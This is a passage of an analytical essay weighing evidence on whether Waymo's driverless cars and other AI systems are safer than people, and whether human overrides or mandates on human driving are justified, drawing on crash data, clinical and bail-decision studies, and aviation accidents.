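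The two sources disagree most about San Francisco. Waymo reports a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes there, its largest in any city. Teoh and colleagues found a gap of 35 percent (1.56 crashes per million miles against 2.40), the smallest among the three cities with a lot of mileage. Because that estimate is based on only 25 Waymo crashes, its interval is wide, from about 4 to 58 percent.

Geography explains much of the disagreement. Waymo's cars drove roughly within San Francisco itself, while the institute's human rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times its benchmark for Phoenix. In the institute's data, the two areas have almost the same human injury crash rate, 1.27 and 1.33. Removing Waymo's correction for under-reporting would lower its San Francisco benchmark only to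 about 4.6.

The outcomes measured differ too. The 35 percent covers all reportable crashes, including minor ones such as dented doors. For injury crashes alone, the institute's figures for San Francisco are 0.31 for Waymo and 1.27 for human drivers, a reduction of 76 percent, though that is based on five Waymo crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for what people report to the police may also have narrowed the gap. For someone choosing between a Waymo and her own car on the same San Francisco streets, Waymo's local benchmark is the better one, although it depends on the company's modelling. In Austin the institute found Waymo slightly worse than human drivers, but based on only two crashes.

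The studies are less independent than they look, since both use Waymo's mileage data and the crash reports it filed. Both are also affected by empty cars, which have fewer people to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the institute's crashes, 31 had nobody inside. Jang compared how often crashes injured anyone and calculated that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human crashes. Empty cars cannot explain most of Waymo's overall gain, because crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82 percent, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the seat. But under a mandate, commuters would be riding in their driverless cars, so this part of the benefit would be smaller.

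An earlier test used insurance claims. Swiss Re, which insures insurers, and Waymo studied Waymo's first 3.8 million driverless miles and found 76 percent fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers and no injury claims. A 2024 follow-up covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two injury claims over that distance, 88 and 92 percent below the human rates. Claims usefully supplement police records because they don't depend on which crashes people report to the police, and liability claims also partly reflect who was to blame.

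### Why deaths are harder to compare

Deaths matter most, but they are too rare to compare quickly. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a US rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022 and a range of about 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014.

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the rate of an event that has not yet happened. If no events have occurred in n miles, the true rate is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. A fleet would need to drive about 224 million miles without a death to show, at that confidence level, that its death rate was below 1.34 per 100 million miles.

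Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using the 2013 death rate of 1.09, they arrived at 275 million miles in the best case, in which no one died. Driving that far would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years, running day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring a fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would require observing about 96 deaths, since (1.96/0.2)² is 96. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles. They concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before companies sold them.

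Waymo has now driven almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, and two people have died in crashes involving its cars over that distance. In January 2025 a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe died after he ran into the back of a Waymo turning into a car park and another car hit him. The Waymo was travelling at 8 mph, according to the federal record reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. A third person died in Dallas in August 2026, outside the cities and dates that Waymo's figures cover. A car struck him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's car does not appear to have started any of the three crashes.

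A fair comparison still has to include fatal crashes that were not Waymo's fault, because the human benchmark includes drivers who were not to blame. The national rate is the wrong benchmark because it counts deaths instead of crashed vehicles and includes freeways and country roads. In the institute's data, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on city streets, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about six fatal crashes in its 271.3 million miles. It had at least two. The 95 percent confidence interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.22, so Waymo's rate of fatal crashes could be anywhere from 4 to 120 percent of the human rate.

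Nobody has yet shown that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, though they probably are. Counting serious injuries is only a partial substitute for counting deaths. Two of Waymo's three serious crashes appear to be the fatal ones in San Francisco and Tempe, whereas roughly one in ten serious crashes involving human drivers is fatal. This difference may be chance because the numbers are so small, but it is a reason not to assume that deaths have also fallen by 95 percent.

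Waymo has tried to work around the problem by simulating real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations on its own product, so they deserve less weight than the product's record on the road.

Better evidence may arrive soon. If Waymo continued to have fatal crashes at a third of the human rate, it would have three after about 410 million miles, compared with the nine expected of human drivers. That difference would be just large enough to rule out equal rates. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo would reach that mileage in the first half of 2027. Waiting for this evidence also has a downside, since people continue to die in ordinary cars.

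### An average driver or a sober one

If Waymo's cars really do cause less of every kind of harm, that is a strong reason to allow them on the road, because each mile they take over from an average driver becomes safer. Forcing people to give up driving requires more justification, partly because the benchmark is the average driver.

The human rates in these studies include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues say that beating such a benchmark does not make a car "safe", because the benchmark measures how people drive, not how well they could. For a mandate, the right comparison is arguably with how people would drive under cheaper, less intrusive laws. If automatic emergency braking and better enforcement of drunk-driving laws could achieve half the gain, a ban on human driving should be credited with only the other half.

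Car safety features seem to explain only a little of Waymo's advantage. The follow-up Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and Waymo still had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims. The reductions were 88 and 92 percent against all human-driven cars, which implies that drivers of the newer cars had about 14 percent fewer property-damage claims and 20 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Most cars from those years lacked the stricter emergency braking that regulators now want, so the newest cars may do better.

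Sobriety is harder to study, because nobody knows how many miles people drive sober. Crashes involving a drunk driver account for 30 percent of traffic deaths nationally. If the share is the same on Waymo's streets, excluding those crashes would reduce the expected number of fatal crashes from six to about four, compared with at least two for Waymo. Waymo uses its own model of an unimpaired, attentive driver to judge how well its software avoids collisions, but it has no crash rate for such drivers.

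### Roads outside the record

Waymo's figures leave out freeways and come from five areas that get little snow. In the institute's data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes took place on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human crashes. About a fifth of the human crashes were on roads with limits above 45 mph, where Waymo had none. The record therefore provides very little evidence of how safe Waymo's cars would be on a country road at night.

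The system can also fail when it leaves the roads it is qualified to drive on. Understanding AI describes how a routing error in October 2025 sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it was not qualified to drive. It stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. A mandate covering all roads would need cars that can handle every road, because a car that stops on a road it can't handle can endanger others.

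Waymo is expanding beyond the cities in its published record. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, describes one of its cars in a city with snowy winters, and The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash* describes a newer model in Las Vegas. The five-city record is some evidence about how these cars will do, but it is unclear how much. In his insurance paper, Jang calculated how much weight an insurer should give each city's own record instead of the average across cities. Even for the four cities with the most data, the weight was only 12 to 46 percent. For a fifth city, the insurer would have to rely entirely on experience from elsewhere.

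Waymo's record doesn't extend to other companies' software either. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It showed 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and had about three crashes per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of the average human driver. Both systems are Level 4, so a law that simply required people to use "autonomous vehicles" would treat them alike. The safety evidence can therefore support a mandate only for systems that have each met a standard.

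### Software that changes after the test

A human driver's habits change slowly, but a company can replace its cars' software overnight. Waymo's figures combine every software version it has used, but as Jang puts it, the Waymo system of mid-2023 is not the same risk as that of mid-2024.

Combining versions is a reasonable way to judge Waymo's general record. Its reduction in injury crashes was steady at 82 percent in its figures to December 2025 and again six months later, after about 92 million more miles in the four cities covered by both sets of figures. Waymo tests each version before release, but the average cannot show whether the latest version is worse.

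An increase in crashes takes longer to notice when the crashes are rare. Waymo drives about 15 million miles a month and has around ten injury crashes in that time. If a new software version doubled that rate, the extra crashes would probably stand out within a month. Serious crashes happen about once in 90 million miles, or every six months. A version that tripled their rate would cause one about every two months. It would be running on every car in the fleet, and the company might well replace it before anyone saw a pattern.

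### The careful driver

A mandate would bind people who drive much better than average and so have less to gain from it. One example is a careful Phoenix driver with thirty years' experience who drives 12,000 miles a year. I assume that her risk is some fraction of the city's benchmark of 1.95 injury crashes per million miles, and that Waymo's rate there stays at 0.56.

| Driver's risk | Injury crashes per million miles | Years between injury crashes | Effect of switching to Waymo | Injury crashes prevented per year, per 1,000 such drivers |
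|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.95 | 43 | 71% fewer | 16.7 |
| Half the average | 0.98 | 85 | 43% fewer | 5.0 |
| A third | 0.65 | 128 | 14% fewer | 1.1 |
| A quarter | 0.49 | 171 | 15% more | −0.9 |

A careful driver with half the average risk gets less than a third of the average driver's benefit. At about 29 percent of the average risk, she would gain nothing. Few drivers can be that safe, because even a perfect driver gets hit by others. The institute judged that Waymo's cars were likely or possibly the main contributor to only 10 of their 64 crashes, and a careful person faces much the same traffic.

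Her clean record is also weaker evidence than it sounds. In the institute's data, human drivers in Phoenix had 4.63 police-reported crashes per million miles. At that rate, a driver would have 1.67 such crashes on average over thirty years and 360,000 miles, so the chance of having none by luck alone is e^(−1.67), or 19 percent.

How much credit she deserves depends on how much drivers differ in risk. Suppose their risks follow an exponential distribution, which means they vary a great deal. The best estimate of her risk is 1/(1 + 1.67), or about 37 percent of the average, and switching to Waymo would cut her injury crashes by about 23 percent. If drivers differ less than that, she is probably closer to average than she thinks and has more to gain from switching.

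Large differences between drivers would weaken the case for a universal ban. If a fifth of Phoenix drivers had three times the average risk and the rest had half of it, banning only the risky fifth would prevent 12.7 injury crashes a year per 1,000 drivers. That is about three-quarters of the 16.7 that banning everyone would prevent, and it would leave the other 800 people free to drive. However, the risky fifth would be hard to find because crash records identify them so poorly.

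### When the right answer is in dispute

People may argue about who caused a car crash, but rarely about whether one happened. Medicine often lacks that kind of agreed outcome. To show that an AI reads biopsies more accurately than doctors, researchers need to know what each biopsy really shows, and they usually rely on a panel of doctors to tell them.

Such panels can disagree. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015), Elmore and colleagues compared 115 American pathologists' diagnoses of breast tissue with the diagnoses agreed on by three experts. The pathologists matched the experts 75 percent of the time overall, but only 48 percent of the time for atypia, abnormal cells that are not cancer. The three experts, working separately, had all given the same diagnosis in only 75 percent of cases. An AI that matched the panel on every slide would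 have learned to agree with those three people, but could still misdiagnose some cases.

Researchers can wait to see which patients fall ill, but doctors treat the patients they believe have cancer, and after successful treatment it may be impossible to tell whether the tumour would have done harm. If an AI finds more cancers, the result may therefore be more lives saved or more unnecessary surgery.

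People can agree on the facts and still disagree about the total harm. Suppose that for every thousand women screened, an AI finds two more dangerous cancers than doctors do but sends thirty more healthy women for biopsies. Whether the AI is safer depends on how many needless biopsies one earlier diagnosis is worth, and patients who understand the figures can disagree about that.

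## Whether a human override makes things safer

Even if an AI causes less harm than people at some task, it may not be safer than people and the AI together. A society could let the AI decide and let a person step in when something looks wrong. That person can catch the AI's mistakes, but can also step in when nothing is wrong. The arrangement is therefore not necessarily the safest, though many people assume it must be.

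### The condition for an override to help

Let p be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that a person corrects in time, and f the share of its correct decisions that a person wrongly overrules. Without an override, the error rate is p. With one, it is the errors the person misses plus the errors the person introduces:

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

This is lower than p only if pc is greater than (1 − p)f.

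A human override can increase a system's error rate even when the supervisor seems competent. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1 percent of them wrong. Its human supervisor catches half of the errors but wrongly overrules 2 percent of the correct decisions. She fixes 50 of the 100 errors and introduces 198 new ones, so the error rate rises from 1 percent to about 2.5 percent.

The condition is equivalent to c/f > (1 − p)/p. The ratio c/f is the person's chance of correcting the AI when it is wrong, divided by their chance of stepping in when it is right.

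| AI's error rate | c/f must exceed | Most good decisions a person can overrule, if she catches half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.05% |

An override that helps with a mediocre system can become harmful as the system improves, even if the person using it gets no worse.

An override that adds errors can still reduce total harm, because some errors do much more damage than others. If each AI error that people catch would have done harm a, and each error they introduce does harm b, the override reduces harm when pca is greater than (1 − p)fb. In the example, a has to be at least about four times b. Suppose every AI error does ten units of harm, and every needless intervention causes a delay worth one unit. The AI alone does 1,000 units of harm. With the override, the remaining AI errors do 500 units and the needless interventions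 do 198, for a total of 698. Harm falls by 30 percent, although there are two and a half times as many errors.

Human overrides can also increase total harm while reducing the number of errors, if the person's errors are more severe than the AI's. If an AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, the same supervisor cuts the error rate to 6.8 percent. But if the errors she introduces are five times as harmful as the AI's, perhaps because she dismisses tumours that the AI had correctly flagged, total harm rises by 40 percent.

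If a passenger in a Phoenix Waymo could grab the wheel and prevent half of its 0.56 injury crashes per million miles, the override would make her safer only if she caused fewer than 0.28 injury crashes per million miles by grabbing it when she shouldn't. If she did that once every thousand miles, fewer than one in about 3,600 of those grabs would have to cause an injury crash. Assuming she could prevent half is generous, since a passenger can do little about a vehicle that hits the Waymo from behind.

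### Experiments with people and AI together

Almost no studies report c and f directly, but many report how well people, an AI, and the two together perform the same task. These results show whether the person's corrections outweigh the person's mistakes.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). In more than 95 percent of the systems the person made the final decision, so these were mostly tests of an override.

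The average combines two large, opposite effects. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One set of experiments in the review used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and people using the AI 69 percent. At identifying birds, the AI again scored 73 percent, people 81 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This is a problem for defenders of the override, because nobody would propose a mandate unless the AI was better than the person.

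The loss has not gone away in newer experiments, though there was some reason to think it might be temporary. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall effect in either direction among its 2022–23 studies. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the review in *AutoAnalysis* to cover generative AI and found a loss of 0.35, drawn from almost entirely different experiments. I would not put much weight on the loss having grown, because only 171 of the update's 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction with fairly small human checks.

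People sometimes accept an AI's mistakes and sometimes overrule its correct judgments. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a lie-detection model was right 90 percent of the time, while people who saw its verdicts were right 76 percent of the time. That gap means they overruled between 16 and 27 percent of its correct verdicts. Some of them may have been reluctant to call anyone a liar based on a machine's verdict, which is reasonable if a false accusation is much worse than a missed lie.

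In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people trusted the AI too much. On questions where the AI had low confidence, they adopted 77 percent of its correct suggestions and 61 percent of its wrong ones, which made them only 1.7 times more likely to reject a wrong suggestion than a correct one. Even if every rejection of a wrong suggestion had led to the right answer, overrides at that ratio would have improved accuracy only where the AI was wrong more than 37 percent of the time. People who rejected a wrong suggestion got the answer right just 29 percent of the time.

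One approach is to ask for human judgment only where the AI is likely to be wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 factual sentences written by an AI. Their checking model classified 87.7 percent of them correctly, compared with 80.6 percent for the majority vote of several people. They then sent people only the 280 sentences on which the model was least confident. People were right on 71.3 percent of these and the model on 60.5 percent, so the combined accuracy across all the sentences rose to 89.3 percent. It rose to 91.3 percent when people saw the evidence the model had found but not its verdict. When people also saw the verdict and the model's confidence, they relied on the model too much.

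The gain was modest, but it came from a task at which the AI was clearly better overall. The gain depended on the model's confidence being a fair guide to its accuracy, because a system that is confidently wrong would not refer those cases to a human.

### Doctors with and without AI

The best trials of professionals working with AI are in medicine. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as well as their usual reference sources. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

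The trial did not isolate the effect of a human override, because the doctors had to decide what to ask the AI, whereas a researcher had refined the prompt for the AI-only runs. Some of the gap may therefore reflect poorly chosen questions rather than doctors rejecting good answers.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) removed much of that problem in *From Tool to Teammate*. Seventy doctors pasted the cases into a customised version of GPT-4, which gave its own view and could then compare it with theirs. Doctors scored 75 percent with conventional resources, 82 percent when they answered before seeing the AI's opinion, and 85 percent when the AI went first. The AI alone scored 87 or 90 percent (the paper gives both), not significantly more than the doctors who used it, though that baseline came from only 30 AI responses. This is still the most encouraging result here for keeping the doctor's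 final say, because a better way of working together nearly closed the gap between the doctors and the AI.

The trial also suggested that a person's involvement can raise p itself, which the formula leaves out. When doctors submitted their own answers with the case, the AI seemed to drift towards them, even though it had been instructed to analyse the case independently first.

A larger gap appeared with a newer model and harder cases. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, on complex written cases. The correct diagnosis was among their top three 37.2 percent of the time without AI and 57.5 percent after they saw GPT-5's suggestions. For GPT-5 alone, the figure was 77.1 percent.

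In 178 of this trial's responses, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Both were right from the start in at most 69 other responses, so the doctors' final answers were wrong in at least 37 percent of the cases GPT-5 got right. GPT-5 was wrong only about 23 percent of the time, so even if the doctors had caught every one of its errors, they would have been less accurate than GPT-5.

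Bentegeac and colleagues also found that only one initially correct diagnosis became wrong after a bad suggestion. Other doctors have been easier to mislead:

- NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in AI, could consult ChatGPT about six cases. Those whose version contained deliberate, serious errors had significantly lower scores.
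- *From model failure to system harm* cites a study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them image-based explanations of its advice did not significantly protect them.
- *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that radiologists rated only 20 to 46 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI had suggested a wrong rating.

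The mammogram result is close to a direct measure of c, and it shows that c is low even for people whose job is reading such images. But experiments like these plant far more errors than a good system makes, and a doctor who knew the AI was often wrong might check more carefully.

Doctors can still improve on the AI's diagnoses. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups that pooled human and AI opinions beat either kind alone, because people and machines tend to make different errors. Such a group still counts the AI's opinion when a doctor disagrees with it, whereas an override discards it.

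These trials are much better evidence for giving doctors AI than for removing doctors, because they used written cases that someone had already tidied up. A doctor at a bedside can notice that the patient is limping or leaving something out, and the AI may never receive that information. A hospital that took the final say from its doctors because of these trials would be assuming that such observations rarely matter.

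### Judges who overrule a risk score

Unlike the medical trials, bail decisions include thousands of real overrides with real consequences. American judges decide whether to release or jail a defendant before trial, and many see a computer-generated score that predicts whether the defendant will miss court or be arrested again.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overruled the algorithm in 18 percent of cases. They jailed 12 percent of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended jailing.

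Comparing the two sets of decisions is difficult because nobody can see what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers got round this by relying on the court's more or less random assignment of judges to cases. Lenient judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their cases show how such defendants behave when free. The researchers then estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They kept each judge's overall release rate the same, so that a judge wouldn't count as less accurate than the algorithm merely for being more lenient.

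On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent would have done better by overriding it at random.

The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They had similar politics and years of experience to their colleagues and overruled it about as often, though fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the less accurate judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail.

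It would be hard to let only the good judges keep their override, because Angelova and colleagues say that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to show reliably which ones are good, even with hundreds of cases each. Risky drivers are hard to identify from their crash records for the same reason.

Judges may also be able to do better than they did in this setting. They usually decided before the hearing, from a written report, and the hearing itself lasted less than five minutes. The study doesn't show whether a judge who spent half an hour with the defendant would learn more that justified overruling an algorithm, or would only become more confident.

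### The collision over Überlingen

After one air disaster, regulators restricted a human override because people had used it to overrule a machine that was working correctly. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were on course to collide at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main phone lines and one of the centre's own conflict warnings, and controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger couldn't reach him.

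Both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system. The last minute went as follows:

1. About 50 seconds before the collision, the systems warned both crews of nearby traffic.
2. Seven seconds later the controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend.
3. The Tupolev's crew began to do so. Then their system told them to climb, while the Boeing's system told its pilots to descend.
4. The Boeing's pilots followed their system. The Tupolev's crew discussed the contradiction, the controller repeated his instruction, and they continued down.
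5. The Boeing's system called for a faster descent and the Tupolev's for a faster climb. The controller, who thought he had solved the problem, had turned to another aircraft and missed the Boeing crew's report that they were descending.
6. The aircraft collided at just under 35,000 feet, and all 71 people died.

The controller's instruction would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. It was fatal because the two systems had already coordinated for one aircraft to climb and the other to descend, and he had no way to see this. When machines coordinate, a person who overrides one of them can make the other's correct action wrong. The same could happen with self-driving cars that coordinate their swerves.

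A near miss over Japan in January 2001 had followed the same pattern. One Japan Airlines crew obeyed a controller and descended despite their collision-avoidance system's instruction to climb, while the other crew followed their system's instruction to descend. The aircraft missed each other, but the violent manoeuvre injured about 100 people. International rules at the time were unclear about which instruction took priority. From late 2003, they explicitly required pilots to follow the system even if the controller contradicted it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

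So regulators removed the controller's override during those few seconds but left the pilots a narrow one. Pilots can see or feel some things the system does not account for, such as an approaching stall.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes are the usual counterexample when someone draws too general a lesson from Überlingen. In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both, a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, so an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly moved the tail surface to push the nose down.

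In principle, the pilots could override MCAS. Switches on the control wheel countered each nose-down push, and two other switches cut the electric power to the tail surface. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the bad sensor set off several misleading warnings at once. The Lion Air captain countered the system more than twenty times before handing over to his co-pilot, and they lost control soon afterwards. The Ethiopian crew knew about the danger and cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail surface by hand. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

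Both cockpits had an override, but c was low because the pilots had too little information, time and physical strength to use it. That doesn't support removing the override. The evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. With help from an off-duty pilot, they cut the power to the tail surface and landed safely.

The crashes also show why p should be estimated for the situation a person is in, not averaged over the system's whole record. MCAS caused no trouble on the vast majority of flights, but once the sensor had failed, MCAS was wrong almost every time it acted. If a pilot steps in only when her instruments disagree, p is far above its average in those cases, and even a clumsy override can make things safer.

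Before the aircraft flew passengers again, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, to act only once each time the nose rose too high, and never to push harder than pilots could counter by pulling back. This both lowered p and raised c. MCAS was a simple program that nobody had shown to be safer than pilots, so it is a poor guide to how often a good AI will fail. It better illustrates what can happen when designers rely on a person to correct the errors of a machine that the person doesn't understand.

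### Handing a car back to its driver

When a partly automated system such as Super Cruise fails, the driver must notice, work out what is happening on the road, and act, often within seconds and after a long stretch of doing nothing. The difficulty of doing this is known as the handover problem.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, writing about factories and cockpits, described why people struggle to take over from automated systems. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator the rest, which tend to be the rare and difficult cases. The operator also has to monitor the system, and people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. Operators gradually lose skill as well, so they are least able to step in when they are needed.

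Suppose a self-driving car needs its driver to take over once every 500 miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year will take over about twice a month and will probably stay wary. If the car needs her only once every 50,000 miles, she will need to take over about once every four years. The car fails a hundredth as often, but she is much less likely to be looking at the road when it does. In the formula, c falls as p falls, and an unexpected failure may do more damage than a frequent one that drivers watch for.

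In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. Uber had turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and relied on the operator behind the wheel to handle emergencies. The operator was looking down until about a second before impact. The factory-fitted braking might have handled the emergency better than the operator did.

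More warning helps drivers take over. International rules for cars that let drivers look away in some conditions require at least ten seconds between the request to take over and the point at which the car starts to stop by itself. At 70 mph, the car covers more than 300 metres in that time. But the car can only give ten seconds' warning of problems it detects ten seconds ahead, so it can't give that much warning of a child running into the road.

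Waymo avoids the handover by never asking its passengers to drive. But a car that stops by itself can be dangerous too, as the one near the Golden Gate Bridge showed. No one appears to have published a comparison of the same driverless cars with and without a passenger who can take the wheel, so for driving this premise rests mostly on evidence from weaker systems and from how people behave at other tasks.

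### Rules that put a person in charge

Many laws and agency rules rely on a human reviewer to keep automated decisions safe. Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 of them and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green argues that most of the evidence indicates they can't. He thinks the rules therefore do harm, because they make it look acceptable for a government to use a faulty algorithm and let the agency and the software company blame the reviewer when it goes wrong.

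Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that any human oversight it promises will work. He also wants the public to be able to review and approve the plan before the agency adopts it. If people can't catch a system's errors, the system has to be good enough without them, and many government algorithms are not. Supporters of mandates might cite Green, but his conclusion goes against their position, and he does not propose trusting the algorithm without the reviewer.

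His criticism is strongest against a nominal override, where a reviewer has hundreds of files and a few minutes for each, and weaker against a tested one. The doctors who worked with GPT-4 in a structured way came close to its score, and DeepMind's raters improved on a model that outperformed them. Some laws guarantee human review for reasons unrelated to accuracy, and those reasons would still hold even if every reviewer made decisions slightly worse.

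### When to keep, narrow or remove it

On safety grounds alone, the case for keeping a full override is strongest where the AI has little or no track record. We don't yet know how reliable a self-driving car is on its first snowy road, a diagnostic model is in a new hospital, or any system is just after a major software change. A trained monitor can be worth having until there is enough evidence to tell, provided the job is designed to keep the monitor alert.

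It also makes sense to keep overrides that do little harm when people misuse them. A button that asks a driverless taxi to pull over at the next safe place will mostly just delay people who press it needlessly, but someone who grabs a steering wheel in error at 60 mph can kill people. Legislators who want to leave passengers some power over a very safe car should prefer the button.

Narrowing the human override is usually the better choice when the AI does better on average but people have information it lacks. A court could let judges overrule a risk score only for a stated reason that the score leaves out, such as a newly available place in a treatment program, and then check how those cases turn out. A hospital could send doctors only the scans on which the AI's confidence is lowest. Neither plan is certain to work. Judges can cite an acceptable reason when they are really acting on a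 mistaken hunch, and the hospital also needs to check a sample of the AI's high-confidence answers, or it will miss the errors among them.

The case for removing the override is strongest for decisions that take a fraction of a second or that machines coordinate with each other. A passenger can't improve an emergency stop that begins before she has seen the obstacle. For slower decisions, I think the people who want to remove the override should have to estimate c and f for the actual users, as well as how bad each kind of error is. They could do this by recording every override and, where it is safe and lawful, randomly choosing which ones take effect. Without such a test, a low average error rate is too little evidence about the rare failures that a person might have stopped.

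## Risk to others as the ground for a ban

Even if an AI is safer than human drivers, and safer still when nobody can interfere with it, it doesn't follow that the state may force people to use it. Under Mill's harm principle, advocates of a ban on human driving have to show that people who drive themselves endanger others in a way that justifies coercion. Most have argued this by comparing ordinary driving with drunk driving.

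### Lives saved

The simplest case for a ban is that it would save many lives. In a 2016 essay in Verdict, Michael Dorf pointed out that almost 40,000 Americans had died on the roads the year before. He thought those lives clearly mattered more than the fun of driving and the distress of people who would be frightened of riding in a self-driving car, as some people are of flying. The numbers have changed little since. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* reports 39,254 US road deaths in 2024 and an early official estimate of 36,640 for 2025. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, also stresses the tens of thousands of lives at stake, but uses them to argue for adopting the cars faster, a much weaker demand than a ban.

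Dorf recognised that the law doesn't usually work by adding up costs and benefits. It lets people skydive when they could play chess, and it lets them buy any car that is safe enough, even if others are safer. But he argued that what counts as safe enough rises as technology improves. Few cars had turn signals before the 1940s, but nobody today would defend selling a car without them. Human driving could likewise be safe enough now and stop being so once something much safer is available.

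Taken alone, the argument that a ban on human driving would save lives would also justify drastically lower speed limits. Turner (2025), in *Choosing Less Harmful Alternatives*, cites the philosopher Alastair Norcross's observation that such limits would prevent many deaths, but societies refuse them because they want to travel quickly. An advocate of a ban therefore needs to explain why safety should outweigh people's wish to drive when it doesn't outweigh their wish to travel quickly. The usual explanation is that a lower speed limit makes travel worse, while a good driverless car gets people to the same place just as well.

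### The drunk robot

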